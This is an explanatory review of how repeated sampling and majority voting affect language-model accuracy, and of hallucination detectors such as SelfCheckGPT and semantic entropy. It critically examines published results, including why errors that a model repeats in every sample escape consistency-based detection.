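High coverage can come from guessing. Twenty random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 99.7% of the time. Lucky guesses are less of a concern on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning by Llama-3-8B that ended in the right answer and judged more than 90% of them to be sound, including most of those on problems that the model rarely solved. The model had usually worked out the answer properly in those samples, but the majority vote provided no way to tell them from the rest.

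Coverage becomes useful when there is a way to identify a right answer without relying on the vote. Brown and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on a set of real software bugs and checked its repairs with each project's own tests. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250.

### What the MATH-500 log shows about errors

Llama-3.2-1B got only 20% of the MATH-500 problems right in more than half of its samples, but the majority vote was right on 45% of the problems. If all the model's errors on each problem had been the same wrong answer, the vote would have been right on about 20%.

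On the other 25% of problems, most samples were wrong, but the wrong answers varied enough that the right answer was still the most common. These problems account for more than half of the vote's correct answers. This supports the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues that faulty reasoning is less likely to converge on a single answer, at least for this model on these problems. It also shows why Condorcet's theorem for two options can underestimate the accuracy of voting, since with more options the right answer can win without a majority.

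The scattering was limited. Bay and Yearick calculated an effective number of answers for each problem, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. The median over the 500 problems, with 256 samples each, was roughly 13, the same as for a model that chose evenly among thirteen answers. On 43% of the problems, the right answer appeared in the samples but lost the vote. The vote's accuracy levelled off after about 64 samples, which Hugging Face attributes partly to errors that are consistent across samples.

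## On which tasks does voting help, and on which does it not?

With voting, a small language model has solved a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. Voting has made little difference on yes/no questions about facts and future events, and on hard science questions it has made the right answer less likely more often than not. A vote over many samples returns the model's most probable answer, so whether voting helps depends on how often that answer is right.

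### A million moves without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to produce every move in that solution. The model gets roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, so an uncorrected run would contain about a thousand mistakes.

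They made each move a separate task. The prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy that fully determines the next move. The model returned a move and the resulting position, and the system took a vote on that answer before the next move.

The number of samples varied. The system kept drawing until one answer had three more votes than any other, which usually took only three samples. To see why a lead of three is enough, suppose that each sample gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The right answer is then the first to lead by k votes with probability

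p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a required lead of three votes, the vote on a single move goes wrong about once in a billion times, so the chance of completing the puzzle is 99.9%. A lead of two would reduce that chance to 35%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per move. In the full run, the system made no mistakes.

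The formula multiplies the odds with each vote as if the samples were independent, which is valid only if every move is equally hard for the model. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by counting the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If every move were equally hard, there should have been at most one or two. They found many more when they accepted answers in any format and up to 2,048 tokens long.

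The researchers had expected confused answers to cause many of these shared errors, so the system discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format, and drew another sample. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. In one of them, the model found three legal moves where there was only one, and repeated its reasoning until it reached the length limit. Discarding such answers hardly changed the average error rate, because they were so rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which both votes were wrong. An earlier version of the system had repaired badly formatted answers instead, and so counted more of the confused ones as votes.

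One move still took 18 votes. In two wrong samples for that move, the model made the same mistake of taking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew extra samples. Voting could therefore tolerate some shared error, as long as the right answer was more likely than any wrong one on every move. If the right answer to just one move had a probability of 45% and a wrong answer 55%, requiring a lead of three votes would select the wrong move 65% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would select it more often.

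Small steps also reduce the number of samples that voting needs. If the model had to write out 1,000 moves in one answer, only 37% of its answers would be free of mistakes. With 10,000 moves, only about one answer in 22,000 would be. Two answers would count as agreeing only if every move matched, so at that length it would take a huge number of samples for any answer to get more votes than the others.

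### A defect rate that nobody counted

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents, promise similar reliability for business tasks such as checking invoices and routing customer complaints. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard that allows at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Their system splits a job into small actions and draws five samples for each, or up to 13 if the vote is close.

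If each sample is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of five is wrong 0.116% of the time, and a majority vote of 13 about once in a million. Patel and colleagues give 3.4 errors per million for 13 samples, which they call a 14,700-fold improvement over a single sample. They present these figures as results from three business uses, but their appendix states that the defect rates follow directly from the binomial formula, so the figures are calculated rather than observed. Meyerson and colleagues, by contrast, compared a million real decisions with known right answers.

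The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Patel and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that they used different random seeds and sampling temperatures. Different seeds make the draws independent, but the samples can still share a mistake.

The same paper has a formula for correlated errors. It assumes that with probability ρ all the samples are right or wrong together, and that otherwise they err independently. If p is the error rate of one sample and P the error rate of the vote under independence, the vote is wrong with probability

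ρ·p + (1 − ρ)·P.

Putting the paper's own correlations into this formula gives very different defect rates for 13 samples.

| Source of the samples | Correlation ρ | Errors per million |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1 |
| Different model families | 0.08 | 4,000 |
| One model, with varied sampling | 0.18 | 9,000 |
| One model, without it | 0.42 | 21,000 |

A single sample makes 50,000 errors per million, so even with different model families, the improvement is about 12-fold rather than 14,700-fold. Patel and colleagues state that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99 and still meet the standard, but they made an algebra error. Solved correctly, their formula gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005 for 13 samples. With the 11 samples in their example, the system would miss the standard even if the errors were fully independent.

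Real errors may be correlated differently than this formula assumes, so the table is only a rough guide. But it shows that a small amount of shared error can outweigh everything voting gains on the rest. The paper itself acknowledges that voting cannot correct errors that all the samples share.

### Estimating quantities

Majority voting works poorly for quantities because it counts 240 and 250 as unrelated answers. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) compared it with other ways of combining guesses. They asked ten models from 2023 and 2024 how many marbles, sweets or coins would fill various containers. Two other sets of questions required forecasts of events in 2024 and of Kamala Harris's vote share in each US state. They drew up to 30 samples per question and measured the error as a fraction of the true value.

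The median of the samples was the best method, or tied for the best, on all three sets. It beat the most frequent answer, the mean and the model's single answer at temperature zero. On both sets of forecasts, the median of five samples was more accurate than the most frequent answer among 30.

Much of the gain seems to come from ignoring absurd guesses. On the container questions, Llama-2-70B had an average error of 29 when it gave a single answer at temperature zero. Taking the mean of its samples raised the error to 4,556 because a few enormous guesses dominated. Taking the most frequent answer reduced the error to 1.40, and taking the median reduced it to 0.49. Chuang and colleagues could not fully explain the median's advantage, since it showed no consistent relation to how spread out or lopsided the guesses were.

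For GPT-4, which produced fewer wild guesses, taking the median only lowered the error from 1.04 to 1.00, the same score as answering zero to every question. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging 30 samples removed only 1.7% of the error. Their finding is compatible with these results because they measured errors in orders of magnitude, which gives a single absurd guess much less weight.

Taking the median did not remove the systematic errors. The combined election forecasts still leaned towards the Democrats. In a follow-up on the 2025 German election, the models did worse and the median helped less consistently.

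### Yes/no questions without a checker

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether more samples make a model more truthful when nothing is available to check its answers. Their paper, *Consensus is Not Verification*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. They used five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and drew 25 samples per question at each of two temperatures, 0.7 and 1.0.

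All the questions had two possible answers. There were 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 100 factual questions from a set called BoolQ, 100 from Com2Sense, which asks whether a described situation makes sense, and 100 about events after the models' training. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared five rules for choosing an answer:

- a plain majority vote
- the answer from the sample with the highest stated confidence
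- a vote weighted by stated confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular the model expects each answer to be
- the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

The last rule can pick the correct answer even when only a minority knows it. Suppose 80% of people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know it is Harrisburg, but expect 80% to choose Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%, which is higher than its actual 80%, so the rule picks Harrisburg. Samples from one model are unlikely to contain such a minority, because the same weights produce the right answers, the wrong answers and the predictions.

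None of the rules gave a consistent gain. The table compares a single sample with the plain vote at a temperature of 1.0.

| Questions | Accuracy of one sample, by model | Largest gain from voting | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10–28% | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |
| BoolQ | 61–80% | 5.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Future events | 49–53% | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| Com2Sense | 52–76% | 1.5 points | 23.8 points |

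The other rules were just as inconsistent. Weighting votes by expected popularity raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on the exam questions from 27% to 37% but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 28% to 20%.

With so few questions, the experiment can't rule out modest gains. For one model's vote on the exam questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 43%. The large losses on Com2Sense are also doubtful. One model's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 38.9%. That is possible only if, on questions where the vote was wrong, an average of about 39% of the samples were right. Votes that close should often have produced a different winner at the other temperature, but the winner changed in only 1.5% of cases.

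The majority votes were right on only 9 to 29% of these 35 exam questions, while a coin toss would be right on half. Always choosing the opposite of the vote would have scored between 71 and 91%. The models' agreement was therefore informative, but it usually pointed to the wrong answer, and nobody could have known that without the answer key.

### Does voting in mathematics depend on a verifier?

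Denisov-Blanch and colleagues contrast these results with mathematics and programming, where a verifier can filter out wrong samples. Without one, they argue, more samples only reinforce shared misconceptions. This explains well why coverage is useful in programming, since a test suite can pick out one working repair among hundreds of attempts. It doesn't explain why majority voting works in mathematics, because voting counts answers without checking them. Wang and colleagues achieved their 18-point gains on GSM8K without a verifier, and the million votes on the Hanoi puzzle didn't involve one either.

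The paper's own mathematics comparison also supports this. The plain vote was right on about 74 to 96% of the MATH problems. On the problems it got wrong, the most common wrong answer accounted for 65 to 87% of the wrong answers on MATH and 20 to 63% on problems from the AIME competition. These figures are consistent with the idea that errors in mathematics scatter. A vote usually fails because many samples share one wrong answer, so errors would cluster on these problems even if they scattered widely on the others.

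Scattered errors explain the gains better, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) gives the same explanation. The number of possible answers matters a great deal. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a question and someone takes a vote over 25 samples, without a verifier. On a yes/no question, every wrong sample gives the same answer, and the vote is right only 15% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the vote is right more than 97% of the time.

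Mathematics problems tend to have many possible answers and also tend to be easy to check, so comparing them with yes/no questions can't separate the effects of the two properties. A question such as "Is 91 a prime number?" is easy to check, by dividing 91 by 7, but has only two possible answers. Every wrong sample will be "yes", so if a model usually makes this mistake, the majority answer will be wrong. The yes/no experiment also had the models answer in one word, while self-consistency has them write out their reasoning, so the two kinds of test also differ in a way that has nothing to do with verifiers.

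### Worse on most questions, level on average

Multiple-choice questions lie between these extremes, because wrong answers can scatter, but only over a few options. GPQA Diamond also has wrong options designed to look plausible. Bahuguna found that voting on this set made a right answer less likely on most questions for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, although the average accuracy of both models rose.

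Bahuguna developed the hypothesis on 47 questions and tested it on the remaining 151. On those 151, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% both with one sample and with a vote over 64. Voting made a right answer less likely on 91 questions, more likely on 46 and equally likely on 14. Average accuracy didn't change because the typical gain was about twice as large as the typical loss.

Voting hurt on about two-thirds of the chemistry questions for both models. It hurt on 37% of the biology questions for Qwen and 42% for Llama, but there were only 19 biology questions. Llama is also a weak test case, because a single sample from it was barely more accurate than a guess.

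Ideally, a user would vote only on the questions where voting helps. With the best number of samples for each question, accuracy would probably be 10 to 14 points higher than with a single sample, but choosing that number requires the answer key. Bahuguna tried using agreement among samples instead, drawing eight, accepting the most common answer if at least six agreed on it, and otherwise voting over 64. This took about a third fewer samples than always drawing 64, but accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the full vote for both models.

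### Errors of working and errors of belief

Voting works better when many wrong answers are possible, but this isn't essential. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports a typical gain from self-consistency of 5 to 20% on several benchmarks, including StrategyQA, whose questions have yes/no answers but take several steps of reasoning. Even with only two options, voting can remove occasional errors on questions the model usually gets right.

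Such slips are more common when a task is hard because of the steps it requires. Voting corrects them more easily than it corrects something false that the model has learned. If a model has wrongly learned that a compound is an acid, ten careful derivations may all start from that error and reach the same wrong conclusion.

Meyerson and colleagues similarly distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out). Their main experiment tested only execution, since the prompt supplied the plan. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1-mini had to generate its own plans for breaking up multiplications, and the system voted on both the plans and the results. Requiring more votes raised accuracy to 100% for two five-digit numbers and to 95% for two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but many tasks, unlike multiplication, have no well-known methods for breaking them up.

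Splitting a task into small steps can also spread a mistaken belief from one step to the next. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes systems that work out value-added tax by first classifying a transaction, then finding the jurisdiction, the rate and any exemption. A wrong classification can bias all the later steps. If the most common answer at the first step is wrong, voting selects it, and every sample at the next step starts from the same mistake. Those samples may then agree on the rate that applies to the wrong kind of transaction.

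## How does disagreement between samples reveal a made-up answer?

A model that invents a detail usually invents a different one the next time. Hallucination detectors therefore compare a model's samples to judge whether any of the answers deserves trust, while majority voting uses the samples to choose an answer. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday, a reader had reason to distrust all of them.

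### Why invented details vary

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use two unfinished sentences to explain why made-up answers tend to vary between samples. Lionel Messi probably appears many times in a model's training data, so a model completing "Lionel Messi is a" will give "footballer" a high probability, and nearly every sample will contain that word. "John Smith is a" could continue with dozens of professions, none much likelier than the others, so the samples will probably name different ones.

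Different answers across samples suggest that the model lacks the fact. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model has learned it, because a model may also repeat a good guess, such as Paris for the birthplace of a minor French painter.

### Checking a text sentence by sentence

Manakul and colleagues' detector, also called SelfCheckGPT, works on whole paragraphs. It needs only the model's text, without the probabilities behind it or an outside database. Its most accurate version has four steps.

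1. Generate the main answer at temperature 0, which removes the randomness.
2. Draw 20 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. For each sentence of the main answer, ask a language model 20 times whether the sentence is supported, each time showing it one of the samples.
4. Count 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no", and take the average.

A sentence that only three of the 20 samples support scores 0.85, which suggests it was made up. Other versions replace the yes/no question with a comparison that takes less compute. One uses a small model that detects contradictions. Another looks for words in the sentence that rarely appear in the samples, and even this simple check worked fairly well.

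To test the detector, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They also tried replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which measure how reliably a detector picks out the sentences it is looking for. A perfect detector scores 100, and random guessing scores the percentage of such sentences in the data.

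| Sentences to find | Guessing | 20 samples | Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any with an error | 73.0 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Wholly invented, in passages that were not invented throughout | 29.7 | 53.2 | 65.3 |
| Accurate | 27.0 | 67.1 | 73.1 |

The score of 93.4 is less impressive than it looks, because 73% of the sentences contained an error. The model's own samples were as useful as the encyclopedia for finding sentences with any error, but the encyclopedia was clearly better for picking out the invented sentences in a partly accurate passage, which is closer to what a reader needs.

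### Grouping answers by meaning

Two samples can give the same answer in different words, so a detector that compares the words will report disagreement where there is none. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced a measure called semantic entropy to avoid this. It takes three steps.

**Sample.** Draw several answers to the question, typically ten.

Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model judges this, taking the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go together. "In Paris" and "in France" do not, because the first entails the second but not the reverse. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model and tested it on 300 hand-labelled cases. It was right 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another.

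**Compute the entropy.** Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. If p(c) is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

−Σ p(c) ln p(c).

The original version calculates p(c) from the model's token probabilities. When only the model's text is available, a simpler version uses the share of samples in each group.

Suppose ten answers fall into three groups of 5, 3 and 2. Their semantic entropy is

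−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This is about the same spread as 2.8 equally common answers. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten samples.

The formula contains only the sizes of the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning therefore give −1 × ln 1 = 0 whether they are all true or all false, and the split of 5, 3 and 2 gives 1.03 nats whether the right answer is in the largest group, the smallest or none of them.

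Grouping answers by meaning can change the entropy a great deal. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy over the exact wordings is 0.94. A model split between Paris, Rome and London in those proportions would have the same entropy. Merging the two versions of Paris lowers the first model's entropy to 0.33.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the measure on OPT, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. On trivia questions, ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer looks more suspect than a random right one, was 0.83. On questions about a passage the model could read, the averages were closer together, at 1.77 and 1.27, and the AUROC was 0.77. When the model got those questions wrong, its samples often hardly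 varied.

### The *Nature* study

The best-known test of semantic entropy is in Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues' *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They call an answer a *confabulation* if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, with identical instructions each time, sometimes named the right protein mutation, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D.

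The experiments used 400 test questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Some sets came with passages containing the answers, but the models weren't shown these because they would have made too few mistakes to study. Six open-weight models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered each question once at a low temperature, and GPT-4 checked that answer against the answer key. Each model also answered each question ten more times at temperature 1, and the entropy was calculated from these answers.

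Averaged over the 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Three other methods did worse:

- Entropy without grouping by meaning scored 0.691.
- P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers, asks whether the main answer is true and reads off the probability of "true", scored 0.698.
- A classifier that had learned from labelled examples to predict errors from the model's internal state scored 0.687.

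These models are old now, but individual cases still show how the method works. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, LLaMA 2 gave a different function in each sample printed in the paper: one about the cell's skeleton, one about cell division and one about fat metabolism. Semantic entropy was high, and the main answer was wrong. Semantic entropy was also high when the model gave the launch date of a British satellite service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. Those answers agree for most purposes, but the grouping step separated them, so the detector raised a false alarm.

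Longer texts need extra steps because a second attempt at a biography may describe someone's family where the first described their career. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, GPT-4 generated six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three more times. The average entropy of those answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

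### What the authors left out

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to confabulations. They exclude consistent errors that a model has learned from bad training data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They write that the method does not guarantee factual answers because "it does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

Farquhar said in a University of Oxford press release (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." OATML, the research group behind the study, writes in a blog post for general readers, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), that low entropy gives moderate confidence that the model has not made a "careless error". The group also lists cases the method will not catch, including those where training has given the model an incorrect set of facts.

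The test was broader than the claim, however, because it counted every wrong answer as an error, including the consistent ones that the method can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a principal kind of error, since the trained classifier did worse than semantic entropy even though it could in theory recognise other kinds too. This inference seems weak, because the classifier may just have been poor, and better classifiers have since outperformed semantic entropy.

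### How these detectors rank now

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, testing every detector on the same model answers and correctness labels. Detectors that rely on repeated sampling all received the same five samples per question. On question answering, semantic entropy ranked between 11th and 16th out of 17 entries, depending on the model. There are 17 entries because SelfCheckGPT appears in two versions. The table gives the AUROC of five entries, averaged over the question-answering datasets.

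| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction version) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

SAPLMA, self-evaluation and perplexity need no repeated samples. SAPLMA is a classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, and it has an advantage over the other methods because it is trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Self-evaluation means prompting the model to say whether its answer is correct. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its single answer.

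Semantic entropy ranked low even though the samples were informative. A cruder detector, which only measures how many words the samples have in common, did better on question answering with all four models. On mathematics problems the gap was large, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82 for shared words and 0.51 to 0.62 for semantic entropy. Both used the same samples, so the difference must come from how they compared them. The likely cause is the grouping step, because two worked solutions can reach the same number by different routes without entailing each other, and would then count as disagreement. Li, Fang and colleagues also used a different entailment model from the one in the *Nature* study.

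On trivia questions with short answers, semantic entropy scored 0.79 for Llama-3.2-3B, the same as its average in *Nature*, and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B. SelfCheckGPT scored about 0.84 for both models. But which method scores higher can depend on the set-up. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) found that semantic entropy beat two other versions of SelfCheckGPT on all three question sets, for at least one of their models.

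### Is this only clustering?

In *Position*, an ICML paper, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make a more basic criticism. They argue that the main methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty are all forms of unsupervised clustering, which groups items by similarity without labels for the right groups. Clustering can show that the items in a group are similar, but not that the group corresponds to anything real. Likewise, they argue, uncertainty scores measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. Their conference slides give the example of a model that answers "Sydney" three times when asked for the capital of Australia. A user who trusts consistency would accept the answer, but the capital is Canberra.

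The description clearly fits semantic entropy, which has a clustering step. It also fits methods that link similar answers in a graph and estimate how many separate groups it contains. It fits P(True) less well, because that method doesn't count how many samples agree. Chen, Da and colleagues point out that answers with high and low P(True) form separate clusters in a plot of one model's internal states. This is weak evidence that P(True) is a clustering algorithm, because almost any property recorded in those states would produce similar clusters.

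Their own data also complicate the claim that these methods are all essentially the same. They used semantic entropy, a graph method and P(True) to rank science questions by how uncertain a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was about them. Their figures imply that any two methods shared only 15% to 37% of the questions they ranked in the most uncertain tenth, compared with 10% by chance.

The central point holds despite these objections, because none of the methods uses information from outside the model. The best reply is that consistency and truth often go together, and that researchers have checked this against answer keys, which is how they calculated the AUROC of 0.79. Chen, Da and colleagues respond that such averages come mostly from easy cases and hide the most dangerous errors, which the model repeats with confidence.

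An idealised example shows how both can be right. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, each time with full agreement among its samples. Of its 300 wrong answers, 264 vary from sample to sample and 36 (12%) do not. Li, Dai and Li found that roughly this share of one model's wrong answers were repeated word for word in all ten samples. If the user discards every answer on which the samples disagree, 736 remain, and the share that are right rises from 70% to 95%. The AUROC over all 1,000 answers is 0.94. But the 36 remaining errors have an entropy of exactly 0, like the right answers, so no threshold can separate them. Chen, Da and colleagues suggest calculating the AUROC separately for the answers that look most certain. Here it would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

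They also consider the defence that an uncertainty score should measure what the model has learned, even if that is false. On this view, a model that has firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia should get a high confidence score, and its training is at fault. They accept that such a score is useful for research, but not as a safeguard, because it would give high confidence to a wrong answer. Researchers who grade their detectors by whether the answers are correct seem to want a safeguard too.

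The criticism applies more to how people now use semantic entropy than to what its inventors claimed. Li, Dai and Li count a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample as a hallucination that the detector missed. Under the *Nature* study's definition, such an answer isn't a confabulation, so semantic entropy was never meant to detect it. But the study encouraged the broader use, because its title refers to detecting hallucinations and its main score counts errors of every kind.

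Fine-tuning can make some repeated errors vary between samples. Li, Dai and Li fine-tuned models on several differently worded versions of each right answer, and the samples then disagreed more often when the model was wrong. For LLaMA3-8B on trivia questions, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.778 to 0.807, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.775. For Qwen2.5-7B, the varied wording raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.805, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it almost as much, to 0.803.

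## How often is a model wrong in the same way every time, and why?

How often a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample depends on the model, the questions and how strictly researchers define "the same answer". Li, Dai and Li found that about 12% of one model's wrong answers recurred word for word in ten samples, but repeated errors are far more common in other tests. Such errors also seem to make up a larger share of mistakes as models improve, because a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning removes scattered errors more easily than repeated ones.

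### How common repeated errors are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if the model gives an answer with the same meaning every time. They checked a model's temperature-0 answers against the answer key and, for each wrong answer, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and as inconsistent otherwise. They compared meanings with the same test that is used for semantic entropy.

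Whether an error is labeled consistent or inconsistent depends partly on chance. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 in each sample will appear in all 15 samples only 46% of the time, so some errors that a model nearly always repeats are labeled inconsistent.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The larger models therefore made fewer mistakes overall, but comparing samples alone would miss a larger share of them. A larger model may correct some repeated errors and turn other errors into repeated ones, so the count can stay level even if the errors themselves change.

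Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found much higher rates. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, usually with ten samples per question at temperature 1. Among questions with a hallucinated answer, the share whose samples were all grouped as having the same meaning ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions, to 99% on summaries of financial texts. Standard semantic entropy is zero when all samples are in one group.

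The 99% figure probably overstates how often the model repeated the same mistake. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two long summaries can have nearly identical embeddings even if one gives a different revenue figure. Pawar and colleagues had also filled the financial texts with similar company names and nearby figures to provoke this kind of error.

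The paper's results show that the grouping hid some variation. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on the financial summaries. A measure that used how similar the answers were, without grouping them, reached 0.75 on the same samples. For GPT-4.1-mini, however, the same measure scored only 0.47, so its samples may have contained no useful disagreement.

### What high agreement is worth

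Tan and colleagues tested how well detectors separate right answers from each kind of error. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |

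Semantic entropy's score of 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition of a repeated error. The samples of such an error all agree in meaning, so a right answer can only look equally suspect or, if its own samples vary, more suspect.

The other three methods also did worse, which is more informative because none of them compares samples. The model assigned relatively high probabilities to its repeated errors and often labeled them correct when asked. The classifier still did much better than guessing, so the model's internal state contained some information about these errors. Adding a second model's internal state improved the score further.

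When deciding whether to trust an answer, it is more useful to know how often the answer is wrong when the samples agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured this on GPQA Diamond and AIME problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano. The data contain 265,000 samples, with 50 per question in each run at temperature 1. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples on a GPQA question gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%).

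gpt-4.1 reached 80% agreement in 77% of its GPQA results. Its majority answer was wrong 52% of the time across all its GPQA results, and only four percentage points less often when agreement was that high. On the same questions, mini was slightly more accurate and reached 80% agreement less often, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. In a separate comparison, asking mini to reason step by step lowered the error rate of its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

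Agreement was still some evidence of correctness. It correlated positively with whether the majority answer was right for every model and benchmark, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 out of a maximum of 1.

Many of the errors also recurred when different people asked the question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, at least 80% of each person's samples from gpt-4.1 agreed on a wrong answer. Unlucky sampling or an odd prompt probably doesn't explain all of these cases, though on average only two or three people tried each question with each model.

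The figure of 48% needs several qualifications. The samples came from 53 graduate students who each wrote their own prompts for an assignment and may have shared code. Nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding later repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions and again found gpt-4.1 more consistent than mini, with average agreement of 89% against 82%, although both were right on 48% of the questions. Some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key. If so, some good answers were counted as confident errors. Ding also found that part of the agreement came from an option's position in the list rather than its content.

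All three models are old, and none was trained to reason at length, as newer models are. Ding ran a small check on three newer Claude models, with 48 questions and ten samples each. Answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus was the most consistent of the three but less accurate than Sonnet, though by only two or three questions.

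### Consistent models and medical mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared ten models in medicine, but they measured a different kind of consistency. They asked a model to produce something with a certain property, then asked the same model whether the result had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to solve the new question, and it was consistent if it chose that answer.

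They compared these scores with how often each model repeated physician-confirmed mistakes from a collection of clinical cases. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjustment for each model's accuracy on medical exam questions. In the fitted equation, moving from chance-level to perfect consistency about triples the odds of repeating a mistake.

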